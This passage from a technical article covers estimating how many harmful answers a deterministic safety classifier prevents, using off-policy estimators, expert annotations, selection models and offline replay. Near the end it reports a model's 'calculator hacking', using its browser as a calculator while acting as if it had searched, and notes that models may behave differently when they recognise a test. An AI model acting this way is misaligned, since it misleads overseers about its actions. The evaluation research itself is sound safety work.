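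The harm share at the boundary is a good enough approximation for small changes to the threshold. The next table compares it with a hypothetical true harm share that rises linearly from 20% at 0.80 to 100% at the top of the scale, which gives the average of 0.60.

| New threshold | Requests released | Harmful answers added, estimated from the boundary | Harmful answers added, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
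| 0.81 | 500 | 100 | 110 |
| 0.82 | 1,000 | 200 | 240 |
| 0.90 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Classifier off | 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

A provider could raise the threshold to 0.81, collect the new answers, measure the harm share at the new boundary, and then decide whether to raise it further. Each step would give users some harmful answers, but the provider could make a reasonable estimate of how many beforehand. This works only if the harm share changes gradually, as the smoothness bounds also require.

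### Pooling logs from different classifiers

After a change of classifier, the system may answer requests that scored far above the old threshold. Strehl and colleagues treat changes of policy over time in advertising logs as if they were randomization, and their approach applies naturally here.

The replacement classifier described earlier also refuses 10,000 requests in a million, but it answers 3,000 that the old one would have refused. Suppose the provider used the old classifier in May and the new one in June, with a million requests each month. The evaluator runs the old classifier on the June requests to find the 10,000 it would have refused. The June log has answers to 3,000 of them. If 900 of those answers were harmful, and the two months had the same mix of requests, then H is between 900 and 7,900, because both classifiers refuse the other 7,000 requests and anywhere from none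 to all of those could have produced harmful answers.

| | Old log only | Both logs |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0 to 10,000 | 900 to 7,900 |
| Precision of the old classifier | 0% to 100% | 9% to 79% |
| Recall of the old classifier | 0% to 95.2% | 64.3% to 94.0% |

The change of classifier has raised the lower limit on recall from zero to 64%, without any assumption about smoothness. The 30% harm share among the 3,000 new answers is probably too low for the other 7,000 requests, because requests on which two classifiers disagree are likely to be borderline cases, and the ones that both refuse are probably more dangerous. Applying 30% to those 7,000 as well would put H at 3,000, which is therefore probably an underestimate.

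De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, if there is reason to think that the consistency comes from expertise. Applying this here would count all 7,000 jointly refused requests as harmful and put H at 7,900. But two classifiers from the same developer may share training data and therefore mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. Using the classifiers' decisions to determine which requests were harmful would also be circular, because the aim is to find out how good those decisions are.

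Pooling can give wrong estimates if anything else changed between May and June. A new jailbreak may have spread, or regular attackers may have learned how the old classifier behaved. If the provider updated the model at the same time, the June answers came from a different model than the May ones. A gradual rollout that first sends a random 5% of traffic to the new classifier avoids most of these problems, because both classifiers receive the same kinds of request in the same week. A request that only the new classifier lets through then has a propensity of 0.05, and its answer gets a weight of 20.

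### Lenient judges and the contraction method

Court decisions vary in a similar way, because some judges release far more defendants than others. The contraction method in *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this variation to compare an algorithm with human judges. It starts with the most lenient judge, whose cases have the fewest missing outcomes, and assumes that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random.

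Suppose the most lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 failed to return to court. A stricter judge saw 100 similar defendants and released 70, of whom 12 failed to return. To match the stricter judge's release rate, we use the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by their predicted risk of failing to return, and remove the 20 with the highest risk. If 10 of those 20 failed to return, 8 failures remain among the other 70. The algorithm would have released as many people as the stricter judge, with 8 failures instead of 12.

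This calculation uses only observed outcomes, and the stricter judge's private impressions don't bias it, because neither judge chose which cases to hear. But it assumes that the algorithm would also have detained the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained. If the algorithm would have released some of them, the comparison doesn't describe what the algorithm would do. The method also can't evaluate any release rate above the lenient judge's 90%.

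The researchers tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the method as heuristic and says the work showed that algorithms can do better than some judges at reducing repeat offences. Other researchers later extended contraction to immigration detention, where assignment to prisons is close to random.

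A related bail study with some of the same authors, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In its policy simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. These effects are large, but they were not observed in a court that adopted the algorithm.

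Contraction would be useful for refusals if human moderators made the decisions and a queue assigned requests to them at random. Moderators may notice things that the log doesn't record, and in that case the data generally give only a range for an algorithm's performance, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). A single figure requires positivity and no unmeasured confounding.

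Contraction adds little when a classifier makes the decision from logged inputs, because removing the riskiest answered requests until the refusal rate matches a stricter policy is the same calculation as lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70. Data from the most lenient decision-maker are still valuable. If one judge released almost everyone, the failure rate among those released would be close to the failure rate for all defendants. Similarly, a random share of traffic that bypassed the classifier would reveal almost everything about H.

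### Customers with different safeguards

Some providers already have logs from a more lenient policy because they give certain customers looser safeguards. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic offered the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A request that the classifier blocks for one group of customers may get an answer for the other.

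Access to a lenient tier isn't random. A provider might open it to security firms and research laboratories after checking who they are. These users' requests are likely to be less malicious than those from the general public, so the overall harm share in the lenient tier would be a poor estimate of the harm share among refused public requests.

Matching individual requests works better if Y is the harmfulness of the text and the model receives exactly the same input in both tiers. The model would then write the same range of answers to a security researcher and a thief, so it doesn't matter who sent the request. The sender matters a great deal if Y is what the reader does with the answer. Matching can also fail when the model's input includes a system prompt or an account description that differs between tiers.

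Even with a suitable outcome, the lenient tier provides answers only to the kinds of request its customers send. Security firms may ask thousands of questions about software vulnerabilities and almost none about poisoning a relative. Disguised jailbreaks could also be rare, since the system answers these customers' requests anyway. The evaluator would have good data on some of the refused public requests and should report bounds for the others, on which there would be no data.

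### Chance variation in a model's own refusals

Models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, a model that usually declines a request may occasionally answer it.

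This variation doesn't help to estimate H in the running case, because the classifier blocks the 10,000 requests before the model writes anything, and the comparison system keeps the model's own refusals. It can help to estimate what the model's refusals prevent. For example, suppose a log contains 200 copies of a request that the model answers 5% of the time, so we expect about 10 answers. If 4 of them are harmful, we estimate that the model's response to this request is harmful 40% of the time when it doesn't refuse.

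In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often refusals vary. He sent 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks to four fairly small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A separate language model labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

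Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not get the same label all 20 times. With the temperature fixed, the share with mixed labels ranged from 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and from 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

Some of these changes are only between a refusal and a partial answer. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as full answers, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

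The judge also adds noise. At temperature 0, the Qwen 2.5 model gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the responses to nine of those prompts inconsistently. At least nine of that model's 81 changes therefore came from the judge. For the Llama model, only one of 643 such prompts had inconsistent labels. Larsen also used a second judge on two of the models. When he kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, but this filter probably also removed some borderline responses.

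An evaluator needs full answers, and these were much rarer than changes of label. Only 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs (13%) produced at least one full answer. Instability also varied by topic. Larsen classed 89% of requests for copyrighted text as unstable, 22% of requests about hacking, and none of the 15 about self-harm.

Raising the temperature further gives more variation, though not for most prompts. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten responses at a temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of these responses were still refusals. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts received at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal. Such a response isn't necessarily harmful,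 since a model can change the subject or give safety advice.

For the other 62% to 85% of refused prompts, all ten attempts produced no usable answer. The propensity may still be above zero, because ordinary sampling gives every token some probability. At 95% confidence, ten refusals in a row are compatible with an answer rate of up to 26%, and twenty with a rate of up to 14%. The rate could also be one in a billion, in which case no realistic log would contain an answer. But many systems discard unlikely tokens before each draw, which can make the propensity exactly zero.

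Developers may deliberately remove the variation. Howard and colleagues designed their method to make refusals more consistent at high temperatures. The system first generates the start of the greedy response. If this looks like a refusal, the system completes the response and returns it if it is still a refusal. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples normally. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. This is good for safety, but it leaves evaluators with even fewer answers to learn from.

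These rare answers present two more difficulties. First, the random draws that lead a model to answer also shape what it writes, so a response that begins with a half-refusal may continue with caveats. Such an answer shows what this model writes when it happens not to refuse, which may differ from what a model without refusal training would write. Second, most requests appear in a log only once, so the evaluator has to sample the model many more times to estimate the propensity, and those samples would already include any answers the model gives.

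### Borrowing randomness from bids and clicks

Recent work on advertising and recommendations uses randomness from outside the logging policy. Tanaka and colleagues use clicks, which have no counterpart for a withheld answer, but the approach in *Breaking Determinism* might have one. It uses the variation in rival bids between advertising auctions. With a model of those bids, an analyst can estimate an advertisement's probability of winning and use that as its propensity.

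Other people's requests could affect refusals as rival bids affect an auction. Suppose a provider refuses the 100 highest-scoring requests each hour. A request scoring 0.83 would be answered during a wave of attacks but refused in a quiet hour, and the evaluator could estimate its propensity from the traffic. Under a fixed threshold, the decision doesn't depend on other requests. Most providers would probably not want a filter that becomes more lenient during an attack.

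Technical failures are a more plausible source. If the classifier stops responding and the system lets requests through unchecked, the log will contain answers to requests of every kind. A 43-minute outage in a 30-day month would cover about 1,000 of the million requests in the running case, of which the classifier would normally have refused about 10. If 6 of those 10 answers were harmful, the estimated harm share would be 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.88. The corresponding interval for H would be about 2,600 to 8,800.

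That range comes from only 10 answers, but it is narrower than most of the ranges from the bounds. It depends on the outage being unrelated to the requests, which would not be true if a flood of attacks had caused it. The evaluator would also need the classifier's scores for the period, so someone must run it on the saved requests afterwards. A provider that refuses everything while its classifier is down will have no such answers.

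## Predicting the missing outcomes from answered requests

The log in the running case contains 990,000 requests with known outcomes, so an evaluator could train a model on them to predict the outcomes of the other 10,000. This gives a single figure for H instead of the range given by the bounds. The evaluator must assume that what the model learned from answered requests also holds for refused ones.

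### The direct method

The direct method has two steps. The evaluator uses the answered requests to fit a model μ̂(x) of the probability that the answer to request x is harmful. The evaluator then averages the model's predictions over all requests, weighting each one by the target policy's probability of answering:

V̂_DM(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ π(answer | Xᵢ) · μ̂(Xᵢ)

This formula does not divide by a propensity, so it still produces an estimate when a propensity is zero. But in *CANDOR*, a paper on evaluating medical treatment policies, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) state two conditions for the method to be unbiased. The model must be able to represent the true relationship, and the log must cover all the relevant actions. A log with deterministic refusals fails the second condition.

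Suppose the model reproduces the harm rate among answered requests exactly and predicts an average harm share of 25% for the refused ones. The estimated harm rate with the classifier off is

0.05% + 1% × 0.25 = 0.30%

If the harm share is 60%, as in the replay imagined earlier, the true rate is 0.65% and the model accounts for 2,500 of the 6,000 harmful answers.

The usual way to check a model is to hold back some data during training and compare the model's predictions with the actual outcomes. This model could pass that test perfectly and still be wrong about refused requests, because all the held-back requests would be ones that the system answered. The next table illustrates this limitation with three curves. In each, the harm share rises from 10% at a score of 0.70 to 20% at 0.80, but the curves differ above the threshold.

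| Shape of the curve | Harmful answers predicted between 0.70 and 0.80 | Harm share of refused requests | Harm rate, classifier off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, then level above 0.80 | 300 | 20% | 0.25% |
| Straight line throughout | 300 | 30% | 0.35% |
| Logistic curve | 290 | 37% | 0.42% |

The log has 300 harmful answers among the 2,000 requests in that band. The logistic curve predicts 290, and chance alone would typically move the count by about 16, so we can't rule that curve out. Random forests, a popular method that averages many decision trees, tend to behave like the first curve, since they can't predict a harm share above the highest in their training data. None of the three comes near 60%.

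A model that uses the text of each request may do no better. Suppose the classifier blocks every request for instructions to make a certain nerve agent but lets through history questions that mention it. The answered requests that mention the agent then all have harmless answers. A model trained on them might associate the agent's name with harmless answers and predict little harm from the blocked requests.

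### Correcting the model with logged outcomes

The doubly robust estimator adds a correction to the direct method:

V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { π(answer | Xᵢ) · μ̂(Xᵢ) + 1{Aᵢ = answer} · [π(answer | Xᵢ) / π₀(answer | Xᵢ)] · (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)) }

The first term is the model's prediction. The second multiplies the model's error on each answered request by the inverse propensity weight, so that the error also represents similar requests that the system refused. Refusals need no correction of their own, because their outcome is known to be 0.

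Suppose the system had answered each of the 10,000 risky requests with probability 0.1. The log would then contain about 1,000 answers, of which 600 would be harmful, while the model would have predicted 250. The correction gives each of the 350 extra harmful answers a weight of 10, which adds 3,500 to the model's original 2,500 and gives the correct total of 6,000. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it is also right if the model is good and the propensities are wrong. In that case, the model's errors average out to zero whatever their weights.

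Under a fixed threshold, this protection disappears. When the target policy answers everything, an answered request has a weight of 1, so its two terms add up to

μ̂(Xᵢ) + Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ

For a refused request, the correction term is zero and only μ̂(Xᵢ) remains. The estimate is therefore the sum of the 500 harmful answers in the log and the 2,500 that the model predicted, divided by a million. This gives 0.30%, the same as the direct method.

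Software may give no warning of this. A refused request with zero propensity puts 0/0 in the correction term. Choe and colleagues define 0/0 as 0 in their formula, so a program that follows them returns an ordinary-looking estimate. If the model predicts about 25% for every refused request, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.293% to 0.307%, although the true value is 0.65%.

Choe and colleagues prove that the estimator's bias is at most the error in the estimated propensities times the error in the outcome model, divided by ε, the lowest probability of an answer. The product of two small errors is much smaller than either, so the bias can be small even when both models are somewhat wrong. But the limit grows as ε shrinks, and there is no limit when ε is zero. In that case, even if we know the refusal rule exactly, the bias is the outcome model's average error on the refused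 requests multiplied by their share of traffic: (0.25 − 0.60) × 1%, or −0.35 percentage points.

### The counterfactual score of an abstaining classifier

Choe and colleagues developed their version of the estimator for abstaining classifiers. They imagine a customer choosing between two image-recognition services. The free trial of each declines some images, while the paid version labels all of them. The customer wants to know which paid version is better but has seen only the free trials' predictions.

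They define the counterfactual score as ψ = E[S], where S is the score that a prediction earns or would have earned if the classifier had made it. The usual alternative is the selective score, the average over the predictions that the classifier did make. If evaluation data are separate from training data, abstention is independent of S given the input X, as explained earlier. This gives a short proof that the counterfactual score can be recovered:

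E[S] = E[ E[S | X] ] = E[ E[S | X, the classifier predicts] ]

The second step uses independence. It also needs positivity, because the last inner average is defined only if the classifier sometimes makes a prediction for that input.

Choe and colleagues argue that the score is not identified under deterministic abstention, because the classifier could be arbitrarily bad on the inputs it always declines. They don't state this as a separate theorem, but Langford and colleagues prove the same point for logged decisions using two imaginary worlds. Choe and colleagues say that strong assumptions about the classifier's overall behaviour could make the score identifiable. The curves in the table above are assumptions of this kind.

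A safety filter should refuse the requests that would have gone badly, so a high counterfactual score doesn't necessarily mean that the filter works well. Choe and colleagues discuss an older measure, by Condessa and colleagues, that counts the good predictions a classifier gives plus the bad ones it withholds. They compare the classifier from their 100-input example, which has a counterfactual score of 90%, with one that abstains in the same way but would be right on only 60% of the hard inputs. The second has a lower counterfactual score, 80%, but does better on the older measure, at 72% against 66%, because it withheld more mistakes.

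In the running case, the counterfactual score is the share of requests that would get harmless answers with the classifier off, (999,500 − H) / 1,000,000. The older measure is the share of requests the classifier handled correctly, (989,500 + H) / 1,000,000. The two always add up to 1.989, so an evaluator who can't estimate one can't estimate the other.

Choe and colleagues tested the estimators in a simulation with two classifiers. Each abstained on 80% of inputs near its own decision boundary and on 20% elsewhere. Their true accuracies were 0.86 and 0.74, but their accuracies on the inputs they answered were 0.86 and 0.81, because the weaker classifier abstained on many inputs it would have misclassified. The researchers drew 1,000 samples of 2,000 inputs and counted how often a 95% confidence interval missed the true difference in accuracy, which should happen about 5% of the time with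 a sound method.

| Method for fitting the models | Direct method | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Super learner, a blend of several methods | 91% | 3% | 5% |

The direct method did badly even though positivity held. With the super learner, its intervals were only about 0.01 wide on average and usually missed the true value. Inverse propensity weighting was reliable with the super learner, but its intervals were 0.12 wide, compared with 0.06 for the doubly robust method. With linear models, both the abstention model and the accuracy model were wrong, and the doubly robust intervals never contained the true value.

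These results don't cover deterministic refusals, since every input had at least a 20% chance of a prediction. When the researchers lowered this minimum below 20%, the doubly robust intervals began to miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

They did test the estimator on deterministic abstention with real images, in the comparison described at the start, and the interval happened to contain the true difference of zero. That is an easier test than estimating H, because errors can cancel in a comparison. If the model overrates both classifiers' hidden predictions by 0.1, the difference is still right, whereas a similar error would remain in an estimate of H.

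In a second test on the same images, the classifiers abstained at random and there was again no true difference between them. The interval, from −0.014 to 0.008, correctly included zero. In a third test, also with random abstention, the best estimate of the true difference was −0.029, which was only just inside the interval from −0.051 to −0.028.

The researchers' remedy is to have regulators or auditors require some random answers. The methods below use information from outside the log instead.

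### Asking experts what would have happened

A doctor who knows how a patient responded to one drug may have a good idea of how the patient would have responded to another. Tang and Wiens, in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, call such a judgement a counterfactual annotation and use it to fill gaps in a log. They assume that annotations are correct on average for every combination of case and action, which allows random mistakes but not a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low.

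The counterpart for refusals would be a reviewer who reads a blocked request and estimates the probability that the model would have given a harmful answer. We would add up the estimates for all 10,000 blocked requests, add the 500 harmful answers in the log, and divide by a million. Reviewing a random 500 blocked requests and scaling up would give a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points in the share of blocked requests that would have led to harmful answers, but the reviewers' bias would probably matter much more than this sampling error.

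Adding the annotations to the log as extra rows biases the estimate, even if every annotation is right. Tang and Wiens give an example with two equally common situations. Any action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so every policy is worth 0.5. If an expert annotates an untaken action in the first situation only, that situation appears twice in the data and the second once, and the estimated value becomes 2/3. In the running case, each blocked request would appear once as a refusal and once as an annotated answer. The weighting would then treat it as a request that the system answers half the time, and count its annotation twice. With H at 6,000, the estimate would be 12,500 / 1,010,000, or 1.24%, nearly double the true 0.65%.

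Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each logged case's weight between its real outcome and its annotations, so that every case still counts once. They tested their estimator with a logging policy that always chose the first of two actions in one situation and a target policy that always chose the second. The target policy's true value was 1.5, which ordinary inverse weighting underestimated by 1.0 on average, while their estimator had no bias. But the simulated annotations came from the true distribution of outcomes, so the test confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about how well the method would work with annotations from experts.

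A second experiment simulated patients treated in several steps for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The ideal annotation predicts the patient's outcome if the untaken action were taken and the target policy were followed from then on. Doctors seem more likely to predict the outcome under existing practice, so the researchers tested that kind of annotation too.

| Annotations | Typical error in the estimated value |
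|---|---|
| None | 0.113 |
| Outcome under the target policy | 0.013 |
| Outcome under existing practice | 0.070 |
| Outcome under existing practice, with a correction | 0.028 |

Reviewers of blocked requests could make a similar mistake by imagining the wrong alternative system. A reviewer who imagines a model without refusal training would expect far more harmful answers than the model would give if it kept that training and only its classifier were turned off.

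### When the experts are wrong

Mandyam and colleagues studied how biased annotations affect the doubly robust estimator. An evaluator can add annotations to the outcome model, the correction term, or both. They recommend adding them only to the outcome model. They prove that the estimate is then unbiased even if the annotations are biased, because real outcomes in the log correct the model. If the evaluator adds annotations to the correction term, some of the experts' bias remains in the estimate.

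Their proof requires that the logging policy has some chance of taking each action the target policy might take. For a request that the system always refuses, there are no real outcomes to correct the model, so the annotations' bias passes into the estimate. Placing the annotations in the correction term doesn't help, because in Mandyam and colleagues' formula for that case, all of the bias remains for an action that never occurs in the log. If reviewers' estimates for blocked requests are 10 percentage points too low on average, the estimate of H will be about 1,000 too low whichever version the evaluator uses.

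The researchers also tested their estimators on hospital records of patients who received potassium through a drip. The log came from patients without kidney disease, and the target policy was the dosing used for patients with the disease. OpenAI's o1 model supplied the annotations by predicting a patient's potassium level after a dose the patient hadn't received. The outcome was whether the level fell within the normal range, and the researchers could check their estimates against the kidney patients' records. With 100 annotations, the recommended estimator had the lowest error of those tested. More annotations helped at first and then made little difference.

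Some of the kidney patients' doses were rare in the log, which is an easier problem than doses that never occur. A separate sepsis simulation comes closer to deterministic refusal, because three of its six logging policies assigned zero probability to some treatments that the target policy uses. The recommended estimator did well overall, but the researchers averaged the results over all six policies, so its accuracy under those three is unclear.

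A provider could test its reviewers by showing them answered requests with the answers hidden. It would be encouraging if they predicted 15% harmful answers in a band where the log shows 15%, but they might be less accurate on blocked requests, which may involve unfamiliar jailbreaks. Reviewers still have an advantage over a predictor trained on the log, because they can draw on knowledge of chemistry, security or the model's past behaviour that no answered request contains.

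### Treating consistent decisions as labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes from consistent expert decisions, which requires no new annotations. The evaluator first fits a model that predicts the experts' decisions. If the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small limit, such as 5%, the evaluator assumes that the experts were right and records the outcome they expected. Inverse weighting can then handle the remaining cases.

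They tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to investigate a report. If they investigate, the records show whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, and the researchers used the first report for each child.

On the real data, filling in outcomes made no difference to overall accuracy. The researchers think this is because workers rarely agreed strongly that a report needed no investigation, so there were few outcomes to fill in. They then altered the data so that workers screened out many more reports and were always right to do so. On the altered data, a model trained only on the investigated reports did very poorly on part of the full range of cases. The problem appeared only when the test set included the filled-in outcomes as well as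 the investigated reports. This supports the earlier warning about testing a harm model on answered requests. The experiment doesn't show that consistent experts are usually right, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

Under a fixed threshold, the circularity described earlier is complete, so the evaluator would label all 10,000 refused requests harmful and precision would be 100%. A classifier that refused every request with an even number of letters would also get 100% precision.

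A group of independent reviewers would be a better counterpart to the call workers. The evaluator could count a blocked request as harmful if every reviewer would have refused it. But even a unanimous decision would be a label on the request, and such labels are a poor guide to how the model would have answered.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest treating it as a warning when the predictions of a model trained on observed outcomes conflict with the judgments experts are most confident in, because one of the two must be wrong. For refusals, the evaluator could look at requests that the classifier scored 0.99 but the harm model predicts are safe. The harm model may have failed to extrapolate, the classifier may be refusing too much, or the chatbot's own refusal training may make those requests harmless. Reading the requests would help decide between the first two explanations, but the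 third depends on what the chatbot would have written.

### Modelling the selection itself

A selection model jointly describes the unknown outcomes and the process that hid them. *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2017) applies this idea to the ROC curve, a common measure of classifier quality. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, how many harmful cases a classifier catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags. The area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

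Cook assumes that each case has a hidden tendency to be positive and counts as positive when that tendency passes a cut-off. He also assumes that the hidden tendency and the classifier's score follow a joint normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the observed outcomes are enough to estimate the cut-off and the correlation between the tendency and the score, and these determine the whole curve, including the part with no data.

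The only test on real data used white wines that experts had rated. Cook trained a model to predict which wines were good and measured an area under the curve of 0.83 on 1,665 test wines. He then pretended that the experts had tasted only the half that the model ranked highest. The area measured on that half fell to 0.60, but correcting with the selection model raised it to 0.81.

In Cook's simulations, a second classifier chose the test cases, and the results were more mixed. For a strong classifier with a true area of 0.830, the uncorrected figure averaged 0.936 when the two classifiers were unrelated and 0.683 when they were correlated. Correction raised the second figure to 0.779, still too low. When the evaluator could see the scores used for selection, the corrected figure was 0.829. A provider normally has those scores, so refusals resemble this easier case. But Cook generated the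 simulated data from the same normal distribution that the method assumes.

We can try the assumption on the running case by converting the ranks of the scores to a normal scale and choosing the model's two unknowns to match the 500 harmful answers in the log and the 20% harm share at the threshold. This gives an H of about 7,200 and a harm rate of 0.77% with the classifier off. The model also predicts about 280 harmful answers for scores between 0.70 and 0.80, where the log has 300, so it would pass a test on that band too.

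The straight line gave an H of 3,000. An evaluator could use the log to defend either figure, but both would be wrong if the true H were 6,000. The normal model's figure comes from the assumed shape of the distribution's extreme tail, where the system refuses every request.

### Reject inference

Lenders have a similar problem, since they can't observe whether the applicants they turned down would have defaulted. Cook describes reject inference as a credit-scoring method that uses information from unselected cases to improve a classifier. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict which rejected applicants would have defaulted, and then trains a new model on both groups. This assumes that the first model is accurate for rejected applicants. Cook offers no results for the method, but cites a 2004 paper by Crook and Banasik on whether it improves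 scoring models.

In the running example, the first model would label 2,500 of the refused requests harmful. A second model trained on those labels would learn a harm share of about 25%, and it would appear to have been trained on the full million requests. Repeating the process would not bring the figure closer to 60%, because the labels contain no information beyond the first model's predictions.

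Reject inference can be more informative if the lender learns what happened to rejected applicants elsewhere. Someone turned down by one bank may get a loan from another, and whether they repay it is evidence about them, although the second loan may have had different terms. The closest equivalent for a refused request would be an answer the same model gave to a customer with looser safeguards.

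## Generating the withheld answers offline

In replay, the provider runs a refused request again with the classifier off, withholds the answer from the user, and reads it. This is possible because the missing answer comes from a program that the provider still has. A bank or a court, by contrast, can't learn the missing outcome without granting the loan or releasing the defendant.

Replay avoids the positivity problem by running a new experiment. If the evaluator randomly picks 200 of the 10,000 refused requests in the running case, each one has a 0.02 probability of getting an answer. Because this propensity is no longer zero, inverse propensity weighting works again, with a weight of 50 for each replayed answer.

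The experiment shows the text of the answer, and therefore how harmful it is, but not what the user would have done with it. Someone who asked for a recipe for toxic gas might have followed it, laughed at it or closed the chat, and nobody can observe which.

### How to run a replay

1. Draw refused requests at random from the whole log.
2. Restore everything the model would have received, including the system prompt, earlier messages, files and tools, and use the same model version and sampling settings.
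3. Turn off the safeguard under evaluation and leave the others on.
4. Generate several answers to each request.
5. Grade the answers under the same written policy as the logged answers.
6. Store the answers where only the people who need them can read them.

A random draw matters because the refusals that are easiest to find are unrepresentative. Those that users complained about are probably less harmful than average, and those that an abuse team has investigated are probably more harmful. The evaluator can favour some requests in the draw if they record each request's probability of selection, but equal probabilities keep the arithmetic simple.

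The choice of alternative system determines which classifiers are turned off in the third step. If a provider has one classifier that reads requests and another that reads answers, and only the first is turned off, the second will still block some of the replayed answers. The result then measures what the first classifier adds to the second. For H, both classifiers have to be off, and the model keeps its refusal training.

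Generating several answers to each request shows how much the outcome depends on chance. But five answers to each of 200 requests are not 1,000 independent observations. If 600 of the 1,000 were harmful, the usual formula would give a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.63 for the harmful share, which is too narrow if the same requests tend to get harmful answers every time. If all five answers to a request always agree, the correct interval is 0.53 to 0.67, the same as for one answer per request. The evaluator should average the five grades for each request and calculate the interval from the 200 averages. With a fixed budget for grading, replaying more requests is better than generating more answers to each.

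Counting a request as harmful if any of its five answers is harmful would measure something different from H, which is defined with one answer per request. A request that gets a harmful answer 20% of the time would get at least one harmful answer in five attempts 67% of the time, but that is the probability for a user who asks five times.

### The running case

Suppose the evaluator replays 200 refused requests once each, and 120 of the answers are harmful. The estimated harm share is 0.60, and the simple random-sample interval is

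0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.60 ± 0.068

The other measures follow from the harm share and the 500 harmful answers in the log.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm share of refused requests (precision) | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| H | 6,000 | 5,300 to 6,700 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| False-positive rate | 0.40% | 0.33% to 0.47% |
| Harm rate, classifier off | 0.65% | 0.58% to 0.72% |

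The log alone, without assumptions, is consistent with any precision between 0 and 1. Generating two hundred answers narrows that range to 14 percentage points, without any assumption about how harm changes with the score.

The same replays can help estimate the effect of a smaller policy change, such as raising the threshold to 0.90. About 100 of the 200 requests would have scores below 0.90. If 40 of those got harmful answers, the change would add about 2,000 harmful answers per million requests, with an interval of roughly 1,500 to 2,500.

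A sample this small gives little information about rare disasters. If none of the 200 answers contained a workable plan for a mass-casualty weapon, for example, the true share of such answers could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 150 of the 10,000 refused requests. An evaluator worried about the worst outcomes needs to replay many more requests or concentrate the sample on the categories where those outcomes might occur.

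### Checking that the replay matches the deployment

The closest published test of replay is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Applying their results to refused requests is an inference, because they weren't trying to find out what refusals had prevented.

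Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in production. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation were the same as in production, so any difference in rates had to come from the replay environment. Differences in the environment explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that the replay used a different sampling pipeline from production, and they have since fixed it.

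A provider can run the same check by replaying some answered requests before trusting a replay of refused ones. In the running case, 15% of the answers to requests scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 were harmful. If the provider replays 500 of those requests, about 75 of the new answers should be harmful, and the count would usually fall between 59 and 91. A count of 30 would mean that something is wrong with the replay, such as a missing system prompt or a different model version.

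A replay that passes this check may still be unfaithful for refused requests, which may depend more on unusual files or long attack prompts. The check also can't detect a bad grader. Williams and colleagues used the same automated graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all violations both times could have left the forecast looking accurate.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Williams and colleagues had a separate instance of GPT-5.2 classify conversations as evaluations or not. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of standard evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of production conversations. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. Real refused requests should likewise look less like tests than invented ones, although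 many of them are attacks, which may look more like tests than ordinary traffic does.

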